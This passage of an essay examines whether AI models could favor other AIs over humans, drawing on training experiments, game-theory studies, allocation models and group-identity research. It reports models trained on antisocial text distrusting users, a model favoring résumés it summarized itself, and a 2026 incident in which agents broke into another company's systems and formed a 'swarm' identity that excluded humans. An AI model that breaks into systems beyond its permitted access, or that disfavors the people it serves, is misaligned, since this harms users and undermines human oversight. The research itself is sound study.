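| Partner and record | Prosocial training | Antisocial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
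| Person, good record | about $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI user, good record | about $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device, good record | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person, bad record | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device, bad record | $5.4 | $7.2 |

After antisocial training, the models sent an AI user about half of what they sent a person with an identical record. They had learned to distrust a category of people, and continued to even when an individual in it had behaved well ten times. They still sent plenty to the device, so they had not become cautious about money in general.

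Lower expectations do not seem to explain the smaller amounts. When asked separately how much an AI user with a good record would return if sent the full $10, both kinds of model predicted about $15. Either the antisocial models had become less willing to benefit such users, or their forecasts had little to do with their choices. Kumar and colleagues conclude only that forecasts and choices do not seem to change together.

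The antisocial models also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. A small amount of antisocial text was enough to change models' stated beliefs. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text, models endorsed the documents' description of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with OLMo and report that virtually all of the main results held. Several did not:

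- **Expected returns.** With a stranger who had no record, prosocial Qwen models expected more money back than antisocial ones. In OLMo the order was reversed ($12.6 and $13.2), although prosocial models still sent more ($3.4 and $1.1).
- **Comparison with the original model.** Both kinds of training made Qwen send more to strangers than it had before. Antisocial training made OLMo send less than its original $2.3.
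- **The random device.** When the device had a bad record, antisocial Qwen models sent it more than prosocial ones did. Antisocial OLMo models sent it less ($3.5 and $6.5).
- **Sharing a resource.** In a simulated fishery, 6 of 15 groups of prosocial Qwen agents kept the fish stock going for a year. All 15 groups of prosocial OLMo agents exhausted it, as the antisocial groups did with both models.
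- **Helping the user.** The original OLMo would rather help the user than a third party. After either prosocial or antisocial training, it preferred to help the third party.

The best-supported finding is that descriptions of users can change how a model treats them. The details differ between the two models tested, which are both much smaller than the leading ones. The experiment doesn't show models favoring AIs, and further training on text about misbehaving AIs did not produce the same distrust of users. A model could come to treat people badly because it was trained on text describing them as untrustworthy, even if it has no concept of AIs as its own kind.

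### If nothing can be expected in return

According to the theory of bounded generalized reciprocity, people favor their own group because they expect good treatment from it. For an AI that needed nothing from anyone, helping either humans or other AIs would only be a loss, so it would have no such reason to favor other AIs over humans or to be kind to either.

The human evidence is somewhat more encouraging. In Karp and colleagues' experiment, allocators who could expect nothing from their own group treated both groups alike, but they could not keep any points for themselves. An AI that needs nothing from humans may still have uses for land, electricity or computers, so it is more like a player in a dictator game, who keeps whatever they don't give away, than one of Tajfel's boys. Even so, participants in Vyas and colleagues' dictator game gave a stranger more than a third of the money.

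They may have given it out of habit, but a model that imitates people could learn the habit too, whether or not their reasons apply to it. Kumar and colleagues also had their models play a version of the game in which the giver could get nothing in return. Prosocial models still gave more to an AI user on average than antisocial ones did, though the antisocial results varied considerably between training runs. So a model's generosity can depend on the text it was trained on even when repayment is impossible. Byrnes's argument gives some reason to doubt that this generosity would survive long training that rewards only success at tasks.

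The argument also assumes that an AI needs nobody. A more worrying case is an AI that needs other AIs but not humans. If AIs mostly traded information and services with each other, they would expect returns from other AIs and little from people. Bounded generalized reciprocity would then predict favoritism toward AIs, even if the AIs had never learned to think of themselves as a group. AIs now depend on people for electricity, hardware and permission to operate, which on this theory gives them a reason to keep a good reputation among humans.

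### When small gaps matter

People usually give outgroup members something, but less than they give ingroup members. Participants in the 42-nation study gave foreigners about 7% less than compatriots. If AIs treated humans this way, the bias might seem tolerable.

Small gaps in giving do limited damage among people partly because each group favors its own members. In Vyas and colleagues' experiment, participants gave €3.96 to their own group and €3.48 to the other. Each group therefore receives €3.72 on average if both have the same number of givers, but if only one group has money to give, the other receives €3.48. People in a disadvantaged group can also refuse to cooperate, move away or find a different employer, but they would lose these options if the same few AI models made most of the decisions.

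Xu and colleagues simulated hiring by having a model choose four candidates from ten résumés, five with summaries written by humans and five with summaries written by the model itself. Across 24 occupations, résumés with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. An applicant who faces a prejudiced recruiter can try another firm, whose recruiter may have different prejudices, but if every firm uses the same model, the applicant faces the same bias each time.

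How much a small preference matters also depends on how the decider values additional resources. Suppose an AI divides everything between AIs and humans, with a weight α of 0.50 on AIs and a weight γ of 0.465 on humans, which is 7% lower. If every extra unit is as valuable as the last, the AI's satisfaction with giving AIs a share s is

α·s + γ·(1 − s)

This is highest when s = 1, so humans get nothing. If extra units matter less the more a group already has, a logarithm is a common way to represent it:

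α·ln(s) + γ·ln(1 − s)

This is highest when s = α / (α + γ), or about 0.52, so humans get about 48%. The same slight preference can leave humans with almost half of everything or with none of it. A 7% gap in an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would divide the world.

Repeated decisions can widen a gap too. Suppose an AI hands out resources every year in proportion to what each side already has, except that humans get 7% less per unit. If the two sides start equal, humans have about 48% as much as AIs after ten years and 11% after thirty. Real economies don't follow such a fixed rule, and an AI that noticed the trend might correct it if it cared about humans at all.

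Foreigners may also be the wrong comparison. People who treat foreigners almost as well as compatriots often treat farm animals very badly, mostly without hating them. Jones and Rachlin's discounting curve covers only people, so it doesn't help here. Much may also depend on the AI's alternatives. Halevy's players mostly chose not to harm outsiders when they could help their own group without doing so, so a mildly partial AI would be safer for humans if it could get what it wanted without taking anything from them.

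### Redrawing the boundary

Group boundaries between people can shift quickly, whereas the argument so far has treated AIs and humans as two fixed groups. The social psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed that people become less biased when members of two groups come to see themselves as one larger group with a common ingroup identity. In a 1989 experiment, they and their colleagues formed pairs of three-person groups, then encouraged the six members to think of themselves as one group, two groups or separate individuals. Bias was lower with one group or separate individuals than with two groups. Members of the single group came to like the former outsiders more, while those who thought of themselves as individuals came to like their former group members less.

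An AI that favored other AIs over humans might treat humans better if it came to see both as one team. If it instead stopped thinking in groups, the gap might close only because it treated other AIs worse, which would not help the humans who depend on its goodwill.

In 2001, Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tested whether a new alliance could displace even race as a way of sorting people. Participants saw photographs of players from two rival basketball teams, each with black and white members, along with remarks from an argument between the teams. They later had to recall who had made each remark. People tend to confuse speakers they have put in the same category. When shirt colors made the teams obvious, participants mixed up teammates more and relied less on race. Kurzban and colleagues argued that people notice race mainly as a clue to who is allied with whom. The experiment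 measured memory rather than generosity, so it is more direct evidence that people can change how they categorize others than that they then treat them differently.

Language models seem to take up new categories at least as easily. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, one sentence assigning a model to Group Blue had a larger effect than the difference between AIs and humans. Researchers could cross the two categories, as Kurzban and colleagues did with team and race. They would place a model on one of two opposing teams, each with both humans and AIs, and test whether it favored a human teammate over an AI opponent. If it did, working with humans on shared tasks might be enough to prevent a division between AIs and humans, at least while the task lasts.

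An individual's record can also outweigh a label. When a fellow member had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of Chen's 15 OpenAI models favored the outsider, while the four smallest favored the fellow member. But a good record is not always enough. It raised the amount that Kumar and colleagues' antisocial models sent to AI users but did not close the gap. Similarly, Soffer and colleagues found that describing other participants as safety-aligned changed how often models followed them but did not remove the difference between the model's own group and the other one.

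If one sentence can put humans in a model's ingroup, another can take them out, and a model may exclude them even without such a sentence. Soffer and colleagues cite investigations of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The agents had begun to call themselves "the swarm" or "the collective", and they put strong pressure on each other to follow the group's norms. The identity seems to have come from working together, as De Dreu, Gross and Romano would expect of people, and humans were outside the group because they took no part in the work.
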